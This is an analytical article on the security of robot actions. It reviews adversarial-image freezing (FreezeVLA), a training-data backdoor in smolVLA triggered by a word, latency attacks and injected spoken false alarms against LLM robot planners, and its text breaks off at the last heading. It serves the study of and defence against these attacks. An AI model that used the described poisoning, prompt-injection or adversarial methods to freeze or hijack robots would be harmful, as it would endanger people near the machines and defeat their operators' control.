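# Security of robot actions: freezing, hijacking and tampering with trajectories, and verifying that commands are executed

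## From instruction to motion, and where an attacker can intervene

The security of robot actions means protecting a robot's movements from people who want to stop, redirect or alter them. It draws on computer security, which protects data and programs, and on robot safety engineering, which protects people from machine failures. The subject has grown quickly since engineers began letting large neural networks control robots directly, because an image or a sentence that reaches such a network can change what an arm or a car does. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) counts 58 research records of attacks on these systems up to August 2026, 30 of them from 2026.

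A robot arm stands at a kitchen counter with a camera above it, and a user types "put the bowl on the stove". The command passes through a neural network, a motion controller, a communication network and several motor drives before the motors turn. This path includes most of the places where attacks on robot actions occur.

### From words and pixels to an action

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that maps camera images and a text instruction directly to robot actions. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026) writes such a model as π(aₜ | o≤ₜ, l), the probability of an action a at time t, given the instruction l and everything the robot has observed up to that time. An observation consists of one or more colour images and, in many systems, the robot's measured state, such as its joint positions. Inside the model, a visual encoder turns the images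 into numerical vectors, a language model combines these with the instruction, and an action decoder turns the result into a movement.

A controller's action space is the set of movements it can order. For a single arm it often has seven dimensions: three for moving the gripper, three for rotating it and one for opening or closing it. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced an open model of the same name, with 7 billion parameters, that outputs a number for each dimension as a token, the unit in which a language model reads and writes. For each dimension, the developers took the range of values in the training data, cut off the most extreme 1% at either end, divided the rest into 256 equal bins and gave each bin its own token.

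If forward displacement ranges from −2 cm to +2 cm per step, each bin is about 0.16 mm wide, and a movement of 1 cm forward falls into bin 192, counting from 0. The scheme also keeps every decoded displacement within that range, so even a manipulated model cannot command one huge jump, though it can command many permitted steps in the wrong direction. An attacker who rewrites the command after the model has issued it is not bound by this range, only by whatever limits the controller enforces.

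Other models do not use bins. In *π0*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2024) used flow matching, which starts from random numbers and moves them step by step towards a plausible action. At each of ten steps, the model computes a direction v from the current numbers A and the observation o, and replaces A with A + 0.1·v(A, o). The resulting values are continuous, which suits fine work such as folding laundry. *π*0.6* (2025) describes a later model of the same family that outputs joint angles and gripper commands at 50 per second.

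### Action chunks and old images

Large models are slow compared with motors. OpenVLA produces about six actions per second on one graphics card, according to its developers. In *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, Kim, Finn and Liang (2025) report that a single action takes 0.33 seconds on a different card, while the two-armed robots they targeted need 25 to 50 or more commands per second. The usual remedy is the action chunk, a short sequence of future actions that the model outputs at once. The robot executes all or part of the chunk before it queries the model again.

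Systems differ in how much of each chunk the robot executes. OpenVLA-OFT, Kim and colleagues' faster version of OpenVLA, outputs eight actions in simulation, and the robot executes all eight. In *Δ Flow Matching for Robot Foundation Models* (2026), a model from the π0 family predicts ten actions and the simulated robot executes five. The humanoid robot in *ω-0* (2026) executes eight of 25 actions before taking a new image. Black, Galliker and Levine describe the trade-off in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025). Executing a long stretch makes the robot respond late to new information, but with a short stretch, consecutive chunks may follow different plans, such as one passing above an obstacle and the next below it, and the arm jerks where they meet.

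The robot must also handle the delay before each chunk arrives, which *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) attributes to computation and network communication. If the robot waits, it stands still between chunks, as *FutureRTC* (2026) describes. These stalls are part of normal operation, so any useful definition of a freezing attack has to exclude them.

A robot that keeps moving during the computation acts on old images. In an example from *Physical AI* (2026), the computation takes 100 milliseconds and the robot performs one action every 20 milliseconds, so the first action uses an image 100 milliseconds old, the second 120 and the third 140. According to *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025), if the delay is d control steps and the robot executes e actions per chunk, each action uses an observation between d and d + e steps old. With d = 5, e = 8 and 20 milliseconds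 per step, the observation is at most 260 milliseconds old.

An attacker can exploit this gap, because one corrupted image governs every action the robot executes from the resulting chunk. If someone alters a command in the middle of a chunk, the arm moves before the model can process a new image and correct the error.

### The command path

The command path is the software, network, controller and drive that a command passes through between the model's output and the motor. In the kitchen, a motion controller converts "gripper 1 cm forward" into a target angle for each joint. It sends the targets as messages to the drives, the electronics that regulate the current in each motor. Each drive turns its motor until the angle measured by a sensor on the joint matches the target. The camera then sends the model an image of the new scene, and the joint sensors send it the new position. This is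 a closed loop, in which each action changes what the robot observes next and so changes its next action. The trajectory is the whole sequence of states and actions, from the first reach to the release of the bowl.

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides such systems into four layers as an aid to analysis, though real robots differ, and names typical connections between the layers. Cloud services exchange data with the robot's decision software through remote calls such as gRPC. The decision software passes messages to the operating system and drivers through middleware, commonly ROS 2, a robot software framework that uses DDS as its messaging standard. The drivers reach the hardware over a device bus such as CAN, or through electrical pulses whose width encodes the command (PWM). The VLA may also run on a remote server, so that images and action chunks cross a network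 before the robot's own software handles them. In their 2025 paper on chunk execution, Black and colleagues cite 13 milliseconds for this network step with π0, under perfect conditions and over a wired connection.

A self-driving car has the same structure. Planning software outputs a path for the next few seconds, a motion controller converts it into steering angles, braking and acceleration, and the vehicle's internal network carries these to the actuators. Cameras, radar and other sensors feed measurements back to the software. Feng and colleagues place steering and braking in the bottom layer, planning and motion control in the decision layer, and maps and remote software updates in the cloud layer. The main difference is that stopping or waiting is more dangerous in a car. An arm that halts above a counter usually does little harm, but a car at 50 km/h travels almost 14 metres for every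 second that a new braking command is delayed, and a sudden halt in traffic is also hazardous.

### LIBERO, the usual test bed

Most experiments on attacks against VLAs run in LIBERO, a simulation of tabletop tasks. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (*LIBERO*, 2023) designed it to study how a robot retains old skills while it learns new ones. They supplied 130 tasks, with 50 human demonstrations of each. VLA developers mostly use four suites of ten tasks each. LIBERO-Spatial varies the position of a bowl, LIBERO-Object varies the object, LIBERO-Goal keeps the scene and varies the goal, and LIBERO-Long strings several steps together. "Put the bowl on the stove" belongs to LIBERO-Goal. *SPA* (2024) also lists "put the bowl on the plate" and "turn on the stove" in that suite. This is convenient for attack research because the wrong goal can be another task in the suite, which already has its own test.

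Kim and colleagues used a simulated Franka arm whose actions are small displacements of the gripper. OpenVLA-OFT completed an average of 97.1% of its trials across the four suites, compared with 76.5% for the older OpenVLA. Because this baseline is so high, failures under attack are easy to notice. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a robustness benchmark, still uses the original task files.

In LIBERO, a run succeeds and ends when a logical condition on the scene, such as On(bowl, stove), becomes true. The score is therefore zero whether the arm froze, put the bowl on the plate or knocked it to the floor. An arm that bumps into the cabinet but still puts the bowl on the stove passes. Studies usually report an attack success rate, which is the share of trials that meet the study's own criterion for a successful attack. If that criterion is only that the task failed, a rate of 90% doesn't show what the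 robot did in those trials.

Timing is another weak point. Black and colleagues built a new set of fast-moving tasks to study delays because standard simulation benchmarks are nearly static, so a late command has little effect in them. The simulator also lacks physical drives and a device bus, so experiments in it mainly test the model and reveal much less about the command path.

### What the attacker achieves and where the attacker enters

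Freezing stops the robot from making progress on its task. Security engineers would call this a loss of availability, since the system fails to do its work when someone needs it. Hijacking makes the robot pursue an action or outcome that the attacker chose. This is a loss of integrity, since the action no longer matches what the legitimate user asked for. In erratic motion, the robot keeps moving, but its movement serves neither the user's task nor a particular aim of the attacker. This is also a loss of integrity, and usually a loss of availability, because the robot doesn't complete the task.

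An attacker can cause each effect from several places. They can manipulate the model's inputs (the text, the scene or the sensor signals). With access to training data or model files, they can plant a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. If they break into the computer that runs the model, they can interfere with the model there. They can also tamper with the command path by changing, replaying, delaying or dropping a command after the model has issued it.

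The literature often mixes an attack's effect with its entry point. In their survey, Liu and colleagues separate the two and classify each attack by the first boundary the attacker crosses. Yet they discuss FreezeVLA, which stops a robot with manipulated input, under "execution control and availability", a category that by their own rule covers attackers who act directly on trajectories, motor commands or stop functions. Li and colleagues list freezing attacks next to adversarial patches and jailbreaks, although freezing is a result and the other two are methods. The table separates effects from entry points. Its examples are illustrations for the bowl task, not experimental results.

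| Entry point | Freezing | Hijacking | Erratic motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | A disturbed camera image makes the model output almost no movement. | A printed note on the counter directs the arm to put the bowl on the plate. | A patterned sticker spoils the predicted displacements, and the gripper misses the bowl. |
| Training | After poisoned training, the arm holds still whenever a certain mug is in view. | The mug triggers a movement that puts the bowl on the cabinet. | The mug triggers scattered errors in each displacement, and the arm wanders. |
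| Running model | An intruder overloads the model's server, and no new chunks arrive. | An intruder replaces the user's instruction inside the server's memory. | An intruder corrupts the model's parameters, and its actions no longer fit the image. |
| Command path | Someone blocks the messages with joint targets, and the arm holds its position. | Someone rewrites the targets so that the gripper releases the bowl over the plate. | Someone delivers commands late and out of order, and the arm overshoots. |

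Researchers have studied some of these rows more than others. Of the 58 records that Liu and colleagues collected, 29 involve perception and sensors, 16 involve the supply chain of models and data, and only six involve the middleware, network and external services. One record can count under several headings. Liu and colleagues warn that these numbers measure research attention rather than how likely an attack is, so the small count for networks does not mean that robot networks are safe.

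What an attacker knows is separate from where they intervene. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the model's parameters, while a black-box attack uses only its inputs and outputs. Liu and colleagues also describe gray-box attackers, who may know the architecture but not every parameter, and system-level attackers, who can reach network links or credentials. An attacker with white-box knowledge does not have to enter through the running model. Anyone can download an open model, compute a harmful image on another computer, and show it to a robot that uses the same parameters. A person who blocks motor commands may know nothing about the model.

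### Three cases that test the definitions

Suppose the arm stops because a network packet with joint targets never arrives. The effect is freezing and the entry point is the command path, so an engineer who examined only the model's inputs and outputs would find nothing wrong. A single lost packet may cause a pause no longer than the ordinary wait between chunks, which counts as freezing only if the task stalls. The arm freezes if its controller holds the last position, but moves erratically if the controller continues at the last commanded speed. Dropping the packet deliberately is tampering, but networks also lose packets by accident, which is a fault even if the arm stops in the same way.

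A valid command that arrives two seconds late is harder to classify, because it came from the real model and every number in it is correct. It still violates execution integrity, the property that the robot carries out the authorized motion, unaltered and on time. A π0 chunk of 50 actions lasts one second at 50 actions per second, so the command arrives after its plan has run out. Black and colleagues kept a robot working with delays of more than 300 milliseconds, but their method forecasts the next delay from recent ones, and a sudden hostile delay would defeat that forecast. The arm may still pick up the bowl if it has not moved, but if someone has reached for it in the meantime, the gripper closes on their hand. An attacker who deliberately times the delay for that moment has hijacked the robot, even though the command's values are unchanged.

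In the last case the model outputs the actions for "put the bowl on the plate", and every component downstream executes them faithfully. The command path is sound, and execution integrity holds if the actions were authorized. Protecting the command path alone would therefore not have kept the robot on the user's task. This is hijacking only if an attacker chose the plate, and VLAs also make this mistake without an attack. Kim and colleagues found that policies on a two-armed robot with several cameras could rely on accidental patterns in the images and neglect the instruction, so they added a component that feeds the language signal into the visual processing. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also reports that OpenVLA-OFT relies more on visual cues. An experiment that claims a hijack therefore needs to measure how often the model pursues a wrong goal when there is no attack.

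### The same command in a different state

*What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (Ma, Guo and colleagues, 2026) explains that the outcome of a physical action depends on pose, contact, materials and motion, and that small differences in these can turn a safe action into a hazardous one. "Lower the gripper by 5 cm" is harmless above an empty counter but dangerous above someone's fingers. "Put the bowl on the stove" is routine while the stove is off, but can start a fire if the bowl is plastic and the burner is hot. LIBERO's test On(bowl, stove) would be true in both cases.

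The effect of a replayed command depends on the action space. If the controller works with displacements, replaying "down 5 cm" moves the gripper 10 cm in total. If it works with absolute joint angles, a replay straight after the original leaves the arm where it is, but an old target replayed when the arm is far from it can send the arm sweeping across the counter.

Ma and colleagues conclude that a single check before execution is fundamentally insufficient. This is convincing for a check that examines only the command, or that approves a whole chunk in advance. Action authorization is a decision, made outside the model, on whether a proposed action may be executed in the current state. It can do better if its information about that state is still accurate when the arm moves. When images are up to 260 milliseconds old, as in the example above, a hand that has just entered the workspace may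 be missing from both the model's input and any check that relies on the same camera frame.

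## Freezing a robot by disturbing its control model

An attacker can stop a robot by making its control model output a token that means "end" or "do nothing", command one fixed pose, or run so slowly that its actions arrive too late. Researchers measure these effects by the token, by the arm's pose or by elapsed time. These measurements aren't interchangeable, because a model can output an end token without slowing down, and a slow model may still finish its task.

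### How FreezeVLA works

In some VLAs that write their actions as tokens, a single token can halt the arm. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FreezeVLA*, developed an attack that uses this token. In a model that outputs action chunks, it is the end-of-sequence token, which ends a language model's output. If the model produces this token first, the chunk contains no actions. For OpenVLA, which outputs one action at a time, the attack targets a token that Wang and colleagues describe as "do nothing".

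The attacker in this scenario has white-box access to the VLA and can alter the camera image, but cannot see or control the user's instruction. An image that freezes the arm under "put the bowl on the stove" may fail under "put the bowl on the plate". The attack therefore optimizes one image to freeze the arm under many instructions, and it makes those instructions as resistant to freezing as it can.

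The attack starts from an ordinary image and 20 reference instructions, which come either from other datasets or from o3, an OpenAI language model that proposes tasks based on the image. A search program then rewrites each instruction by finding the word that most affects the freeze token's probability and replacing it with a synonym from the dictionary database WordNet. It keeps the replacement unless the freeze token becomes more likely. After ten passes, the program adjusts the pixels to make the freeze token more likely under all 20 rewritten instructions at once. It repeats this cycle 100 times, so that the instructions and the image are each updated in response to the other.

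Wang and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

min over x′, max over P*, of Σ L(x′, p), with every pixel value of x′ within ε of the original

Here x′ is the altered image, P* is the set of rewritten instructions p, and L is a loss that is small when the freeze token is likely. The main experiments used ε = 4/255, so each colour value could shift by at most 4 on the usual 0–255 scale. If L is the negative natural logarithm of the token's probability, an instruction with a freeze probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the sum and one with 0.2 adds 1.61. Instructions that resist freezing therefore have the most influence on the optimization.

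The synonym search doesn't preserve meaning. In one example, "put the bowl on the scale" became "put the bowl on the weighing machine" and eventually "put the bowl on the see cable car". No user would type the last version, but it still makes the image work against a wider range of wording.

### Success rates on three models

Wang and colleagues tested the attack on images from all four LIBERO suites, pairing each finished image with an instruction that the optimization had not used. The table gives average success rates in percent at ε = 4/255. The SpatialVLA model adds 3D position information to the camera image.

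| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0 | 8.3 | 0.0 |
| Image optimized against one instruction | 20.1 | 17.0 | 2.5 |
| 20 sampled instructions, no rewriting | 49.0 | 92.0 | 25.4 |
| 20 instructions from o3, no rewriting | 70.1 | 93.4 | 49.1 |
| FreezeVLA, sampled instructions | 65.1 | 93.2 | 54.2 |
| FreezeVLA, instructions from o3 | 73.3 | 95.4 | 59.8 |

The full attack averages 76.2%. Wang and colleagues report gains of 53 to 78 percentage points over existing baselines, but these gains are measured against the attack with one instruction. Most of the improvement comes from using 20 instructions. The min-max search adds 3.2 points on SpatialVLA, 2.0 on OpenVLA and 10.7 on π0 over the simpler attack that uses the same o3 instructions.

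The success rate depends heavily on the size of the permitted change. On SpatialVLA, it was close to zero at 1/255 and averaged more than 95% at 8/255. Increasing the number of instructions from one to 20 also raised the rate from 22.0% to 73.3%, with most of the gain coming from the first ten.

Random noise reached 16.2% against OpenVLA on LIBERO-Spatial, although Wang and colleagues call noise entirely ineffective. Their table has no row for undisturbed images, so the noise may have caused these outputs, or OpenVLA may sometimes produce the token anyway. Each OpenVLA action token encodes a value along only one dimension, and a motionless gripper needs values near zero in all six dimensions of movement, so the 95.4% figure does not measure how often the arm stayed still.

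### The π0 variant

The π0 result raises a different problem. Wang and colleagues write that π0 ends an action sequence with an end-of-sequence token, but their comparison of the models lists it as having continuous diffusion heads. The original π0 uses flow matching, which produces output of a fixed size and needs no token to end it.

A related model, π0-FAST, does write tokens. *From Pixels to Tokens* (2026) describes it as π0 combined with a tokenizer that compresses movements into discrete codes, and Hugging Face's *π0 and π0-FAST* (2025) presents the two as separate models. A model that writes tokens one after another normally needs an end token, so π0-FAST is the more likely target. But Wang and colleagues don't name the variant, so the 59.8% is weak evidence about flow-matching models.

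This matters because many newer models output continuous values. Among the seven policies in *LIBERO-MOR*, OpenVLA-OFT computes a chunk of continuous actions in parallel, π0.5 and GR00T-N1.7 use flow matching, and CogACT uses diffusion. To freeze such a model, an attacker would have to make it output displacements near zero or, if the controller takes absolute joint angles, the arm's current angles. Those are ordinary outputs, so the attack seems possible, but how well it would work can't be predicted from FreezeVLA's success rates.

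### Whether a still view keeps the robot frozen

Wang and colleagues argue that freezing lasts longer than other visual attacks. When an altered image causes a wrong movement, the arm or camera shifts and the alteration no longer fits the view. If the arm freezes, the view stays the same, so the same alteration should work on the next image. They scored only individual images and ran no closed-loop trials, so they did not test this.

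The argument holds almost by logic alone in a motionless simulation, because a model that always picks the most likely token gives the same output for the same image. It is weaker in a real kitchen, where camera noise, changing daylight and people's shadows alter the image. Flow-matching models start from random numbers, which adds further variation.

Suppose each query has an independent 5% chance of producing a movement despite the attack. At OpenVLA's six actions per second, the chance of at least one movement passes 50% after 14 queries, or about 2.3 seconds. One small movement may not end the freeze, but it takes the camera's view further from the image the attacker optimized. An attacker who controls the camera feed could avoid this by repeatedly sending the same altered image, so the freeze would persist even if the arm moved.

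Wang and colleagues also suggest that operators could think a frozen robot is on standby or has finished its task, and that standard safety monitors could miss the freeze. They report no experiment on this either. Checking the scene would at least show that the bowl is not on the stove.

They acknowledge that the attack needs white-box access and that they tested it only in simulation, so it's unclear whether the alteration would work with a real camera. The alteration spreads tiny changes across the image, so the attacker has to modify the data between the camera and the model and couldn't get the same effect by putting a sticker on the counter.

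### A fixed pose on a trigger word

Poisoned training data can freeze a robot arm without an end token or an altered camera image. *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026) demonstrated this on a real SO-101, a low-cost arm. The arm ran smolVLA, a small open VLA that outputs chunks of joint positions, and had 30 seconds to pick up a Lego brick and place it on a black square.

They trained three versions of the model on 320 clean demonstrations plus zero, one or three poisoned ones. Each poisoned demonstration repeated a single camera frame, added a trigger word to the instruction and replaced every action with the same joint position. This could teach the model to associate the word with one pose, whatever the cameras showed.

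With three poisoned demonstrations, just under 1% of the training set, the arm locked into a fixed pose and failed all 90 trials that included the trigger word. With one, it succeeded in 6.7% of such trials. Bühler and Schutera also scored how closely the predicted joint angles matched those in 80 held-out demonstrations, from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning a closer match. With the trigger word, the average score was 0.94 after one poisoned demonstration and 0.17 after three. The arm still made plausible movements after one, though it rarely finished the task, but after three it no longer made the task movement at all, which is much better evidence of freezing than a zero success rate alone.

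The trigger also worked in the middle and at the end of the instruction, although the poisoned demonstrations had it only at the front. But the trigger word also reduced the clean model's success rate, from about 50% to 27.8%, so 27.8% is the fair baseline for the poisoned models.

Without the trigger word, success stayed near 50% in all three versions, which Bühler and Schutera take as proof that the attack is stealthy. They ran 30 of these trials per model, too few to rule out a drop of ten percentage points. They also tested only one task, one trigger word and one type of robot.

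This case is close to hijacking because the attacker chooses the pose in which the arm stops, and the arm has to move there first. Freezing is the better description as long as the pose only ends the task. If the attacker chose a pose that pressed the gripper into an object, the same method would produce a hijack.

### Inference that misses its deadline

A latency attack makes a model do more work, so that its output takes longer or uses more energy. An attacker can do this to a language model by suppressing the end token, because each further token takes additional time. FreezeVLA instead tries to make the model produce the end token immediately, so a frozen model may finish its computation sooner than usual.

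*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (Han, Wu and Chen, 2026) tests a black-box version of the attack on vision-language models that write driving decisions as text. These models are planners, not VLAs, and their output does not drive a motor directly. The attacker puts a readable sign in front of the camera with text that provokes long reasoning. Han and colleagues developed four such texts on one model, then tried them on three models with 3,000 new road images. Every text slowed every model, by factors from 1.15 to 6.96. In a separate comparison on 100 images, random text changed the response time by no more than 4%, so the presence of writing alone did not cause the slowdown.

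The attack also worked with a printed sign placed about two metres from the camera of a stationary robot vehicle. The sign slowed Kimi-VL by a factor of 4.74, Qwen3-VL by 2.06 and Gemma3 by 2.03. This shows that the attack can work through a real camera, but the vehicle did not have to drive or brake. In one example with harmless random text, a model took 8.2 seconds to answer, which is too slow for emergency braking even without an attack.

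A slowdown factor alone does not show that a robot stopped. In *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026), Gu, Gao and colleagues recommend measuring slack, the deadline minus the completion time. If slack is negative, the result is late by that amount. For example, a robot might request its next chunk of actions when it has 500 milliseconds of actions left, using a model that normally takes 100 milliseconds. A slowdown of 4.74 times raises the computation time to 474 milliseconds, so the arm keeps moving. At 6.96 times, the chunk arrives 196 milliseconds late. Whether the arm then stops depends on its controller, as it does when a packet is lost.

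Driving experiments collected by Gu and colleagues show the same threshold. TrackFlood overloads the software that follows objects from frame to frame. Pixel changes of 8/255 multiplied one tracker's processing time by 1.09 to 1.47 and caused no missed deadlines. In a stress test at 32/255, another tracker took 13.54 times as long and missed its 33-millisecond deadline on every frame. Late results can leave a car moving on outdated information. SlowTrack, an earlier attack on camera-based driving software, led to crashes in about 95% of simulated runs, compared with about 30% for older attacks.

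Gu and colleagues classify freezing separately from latency because FreezeVLA stops a robot from acting without any measured increase in computation. They group it with attacks that halt a robot through false safety alerts, and reserve the latency category for studies that measure or optimize computation, response time, energy or missed deadlines. Han and colleagues' sign attack fits the latency category because they measured both time and tokens. Despite its name, CP-FREEZER also belongs there because it slows the software vehicles use to combine their sensor data, which then takes more than three seconds per frame.

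A hard limit on the number of tokens bounds a runaway answer but does not prevent an end token from coming too early. Gu and colleagues stress that only an enforced limit guarantees a bound, since a model can exceed a length requested in its prompt. Han and colleagues' models were instructed to answer in one sentence, but the signs still slowed them. Even an enforced limit may leave the robot without a usable decision, in which case it stops.

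A model's design also affects how much an attacker can slow it down. The original π0 computes each chunk of actions in a fixed number of steps, so an attacker has less to prolong than in a planner that reasons in text. *VLALagBench* (2026) examines how inference latency affects task success in VLAs.

### Replications, black-box versions and defences

No independent replication of FreezeVLA appears to have been published. This gap matters because related attacks have performed poorly when others repeated them. Gu and colleagues describe EVADE, an independent study of four attacks that slow down object detectors. None of the attacks transferred between detector versions or model sizes, so an attacker would need to know the exact target.

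Later surveys describe freezing in stronger terms than the experiment supports. Li and colleagues refer to "total operational paralysis", and Ma and colleagues describe a robot that can still perceive or reason but cannot execute any action. In FreezeVLA, the connection to the motors stays intact, but the model outputs no movement. The attack also leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so a clean image should restore normal behaviour.

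There also seems to be no black-box version of FreezeVLA. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) lists it among the attacks that need the target's parameters and action space, so it can't be used against closed systems. Black-box latency attacks are more developed. Besides Han and colleagues' signs, *ChronoPatch* (2026) presents one against general vision-language models.

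Some defences proposed in 2026 compare the camera image with the robot's own measurements. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) tested its detector against an attacker who knew about it and tried to push predicted actions as far as possible from their normal values. When the attacker also had to keep the image consistent enough to escape detection, the attack became about as weak as a patch of random noise. This is encouraging for defending against attacks that cause wrong movements, but an attacker who needs only one token may not have to distort the robot's appearance as much.

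*ActFovea* (2026) proposes a runtime safeguard that checks for inconsistencies between images, robot state and actions, and cites FreezeVLA as a case of persistent inaction. Freezing is hard to detect this way because the signals are consistent: the camera and joint sensors both show a still arm, and the model outputs no movement. To detect the attack, a monitor must also check whether the task is unfinished and whether the arm should be moving by now.

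## Stopping a robot with false alarms

A false alarm can stop a robot whose model, sensors and motors all work correctly, because the robot responds as its developers intended it to in an emergency. FreezeVLA needs a specially computed camera image, but a false alarm only has to resemble a real alarm. When the alarm is a message in ordinary language, researchers call the attack semantic denial of service, because it works through the meaning of the message rather than by overloading a computer.

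### Spoken warnings in a simulated home

*Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested four vision-language models as planners for a simulated home robot: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B. For each decision, the model received a generated picture of a room, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript of the microphone audio. It then chose one of 25 functions, including picking up an object, stopping, alerting a person and acknowledging a message. The attacker could add a few words to the transcript but could not change the picture, the task or the model's standing instructions.

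The 15 attack phrases were ordinary safety language. Eight told the robot to stop, in English or Chinese, and seven reported a hazard such as smoke. Steinberg and Gal combined them with seven sets of standing instructions. One set was a baseline that treated the audio as trustworthy. Each of the other six was a defence that told the model to disregard audio, accept only registered voices, wait for three consistent signals within five seconds, compare the warning with the picture, slow down instead of stopping, or work through four checks before acting.

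The share of trials that ended in a hard stop depends heavily on which trials are counted.

| Trials counted | Hard stops, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| All 15 phrases and all seven prompts, by audio route | 2.2–14.0% |
| Five strongest phrases, baseline prompt | 45.0–84.0% |
| Six strongest phrases, one alert | 38.3–74.2% |
| Six strongest phrases, same alert three times | 29.2–80.0% |
| Six strongest phrases, three different alerts | 79.2–98.3% |
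| Four-turn conversations, baseline prompt | 24.2–87.0% |

Steinberg and Gal attribute the 98.3% rate to multi-turn conversations in their introduction, but in their results they report it for Gemini-3-Flash with three different alerts at a single decision. The highest rate in multi-turn conversations was 87.0%, for Qwen3-VL. Without an injected phrase, the models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of trials, so the phrases caused the stops.

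A direct order to stop immediately worked most often, succeeding 33.9% of the time across all models, prompts and routes. Most hazard reports succeeded less than 5% of the time, but a report of an overheating motor succeeded 10.9% of the time. Steinberg and Gal suggest that it did better because a camera cannot disprove it. That explanation is incomplete, since a report of a gas leak, which a camera cannot disprove either, succeeded only 3.8% of the time.

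Steinberg and Gal also tested three ways of routing audio. In the first, the operator's speech and background speech shared one transcript. In the second, the transcript labeled each speaker as verified or unknown. In the third, the operator used a separate text channel. The third had the lowest rates, from 2.2% to 3.9%, but the paper describes it inconsistently, placing the attack phrase in the audio transcript in one passage and in the operator's text in another. The low rates could therefore mean that a separate channel for the operator helps, or only that models respond less to alarms in typed text.

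Steinberg and Gal conclude that the weakness comes from a model's general tendency to follow instructions, though they checked this only in Qwen3-VL. Safety training does not seem to be the main cause, since the normal version stopped in 13.8% of trials and a version whose developers had removed the trained tendency to refuse harmful requests stopped in 14.5%.

In all of these results, the models made decisions about generated pictures, and no robot moved. The phrases were entered as text, so the experiment did not test whether they would get through a real microphone and speech recognizer. The models also choose named functions rather than output joint movements, so the rates can't be applied to VLAs.

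### Why two different alerts work better than one repeated

With Qwen3-VL, one alert caused a hard stop in 70.0% of trials, the same alert repeated twice in 45.8%, and two different alerts in 90.0%. Steinberg and Gal explain this by corroboration. Two independent reports are better evidence of an emergency than one, which is also why safety engineers combine sensors, while repeating a phrase adds no new evidence. But the model cannot tell from a transcript that two different alerts came from the same loudspeaker.

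The models' written reasons fit this account. After two different alerts, 63.0% of the explanations for stopping cited at least two kinds of signal, compared with 46.1% after a repeated alert. But a model's stated reasons may differ from what produced its decision.

A simpler explanation is that each new phrase gives the attacker another chance to find one that works. If each alert independently stops the robot with probability p, three alerts stop it with probability 1 − (1 − p)³. For Gemini-3-Flash, p is 74.2%, so the formula predicts 98.3%, which matches the measured rate. It also matches the measured 95.6% for GPT-5-Nano, but it predicts 76.5% for InternVL, where the measured rate is 79.2%, and 97.3% for Qwen3-VL, where it is 90.0%. The highest rates in the study can therefore be explained without corroboration.

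Pairs that combine a stop order with a hazard report are better evidence for corroboration. On average, stop orders alone worked in 19.5% of trials and hazard reports alone in 5.2%. If the phrases in a pair acted independently, two stop orders would work in 35.2% of trials and a mixed pair in 23.7%. The measured rates were 28.0% and 31.3%, so two orders did worse than expected and the mixed pair did better. This calculation is rough because it uses averages and success rates varied widely between phrases, and Steinberg and Gal present corroboration as a hypothesis.

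### Suppressed stops that return as acknowledgements

A robot that doesn't stop may still get no work done, so Steinberg and Gal also measured disruption, which includes hard stops, needless calls for human help and turns in which the model only acknowledged the warning. When they told Qwen3-VL to ignore audio, hard stops from the five strongest phrases fell from 84.0% to 10.0%, but disruption rose from 96.0% to 98.0%. In most trials the model wrote that it had noted the alert and would continue its task.

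The model can choose only one function per turn, so acknowledging an alert takes the place of a step in the task. If alerts keep arriving, the robot may spend its time answering them. Staff who receive enough needless calls for help may also start to ignore the real ones.

Steinberg and Gal conclude that defences change the form of the disruption but don't prevent it. This describes Qwen3-VL better than the other models. Its disruption rate under attack was 98.0%, but with the same instruction and no attack, about two thirds of trials already counted as disrupted. Gemini-3-Flash's disruption rate fell from 77.0% to 5.0% under that instruction, although it was 30.7% in four-turn conversations. More seriously, every model responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards with this defence.

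### Whether text can separate real alarms from false ones

A robot that works near people must respond to genuine alarms. The argument behind these results is that a rule that receives only the words of an alarm cannot obey every genuine alarm and ignore every false one, because an attacker can word a false alarm exactly like a genuine one and the rule must treat identical words the same way.

The argument is valid, and better wording in the prompt can't overcome it, but it doesn't determine which error the robot should prefer. Let q be the share of alarms that are genuine, H the harm from ignoring a genuine alarm, and S the harm from a needless stop. The robot should stop when q·H exceeds (1 − q)·S. If an injury is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop even when only one alarm in 1,000 is genuine. An attacker can therefore cause a great many stops before ignoring alarms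 becomes reasonable.

A robot can use an authenticated channel, such as a stop button with a protected connection, to check where an alarm came from instead of relying on words alone. This check has to happen before the alarm reaches the model. When Steinberg and Gal told the models to accept only registered voices, the five strongest phrases still caused hard stops in 57.8% of trials on average, because a model cannot recognize a voice from a transcript. Labelling the speakers reduced InternVL's pooled rate from 11.8% to 4.9%, but Qwen3-VL's rose from 12.2% to 14.0%.

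A robot that obeys only authenticated alarms will also ignore alarms from anyone who isn't registered, and better technology won't fix this. If a visitor's sleeve is caught in the gripper, the robot should stop even though the visitor has no registered voice.

Independent sensors can fill part of this gap. A thermometer in the motor can contradict a report of overheating, and a force sensor can detect a trapped sleeve. Sensors are less useful against a bare "stop", which makes no claim to check, and a sensor that detects nothing may be in the wrong place. A robot could respond to an unverified alarm by pausing briefly, checking its sensors and resuming if they detect no danger. Each false alarm would then delay the robot by a few seconds, though repeated alarms could add up to a long delay. These checks are enough to reject the general claim that real and false alarms cannot be told apart.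 How well a particular system would distinguish them is still unclear, because Steinberg and Gal recommend controls outside the language model but did not test any.

### Driving planners that stop for harmless objects

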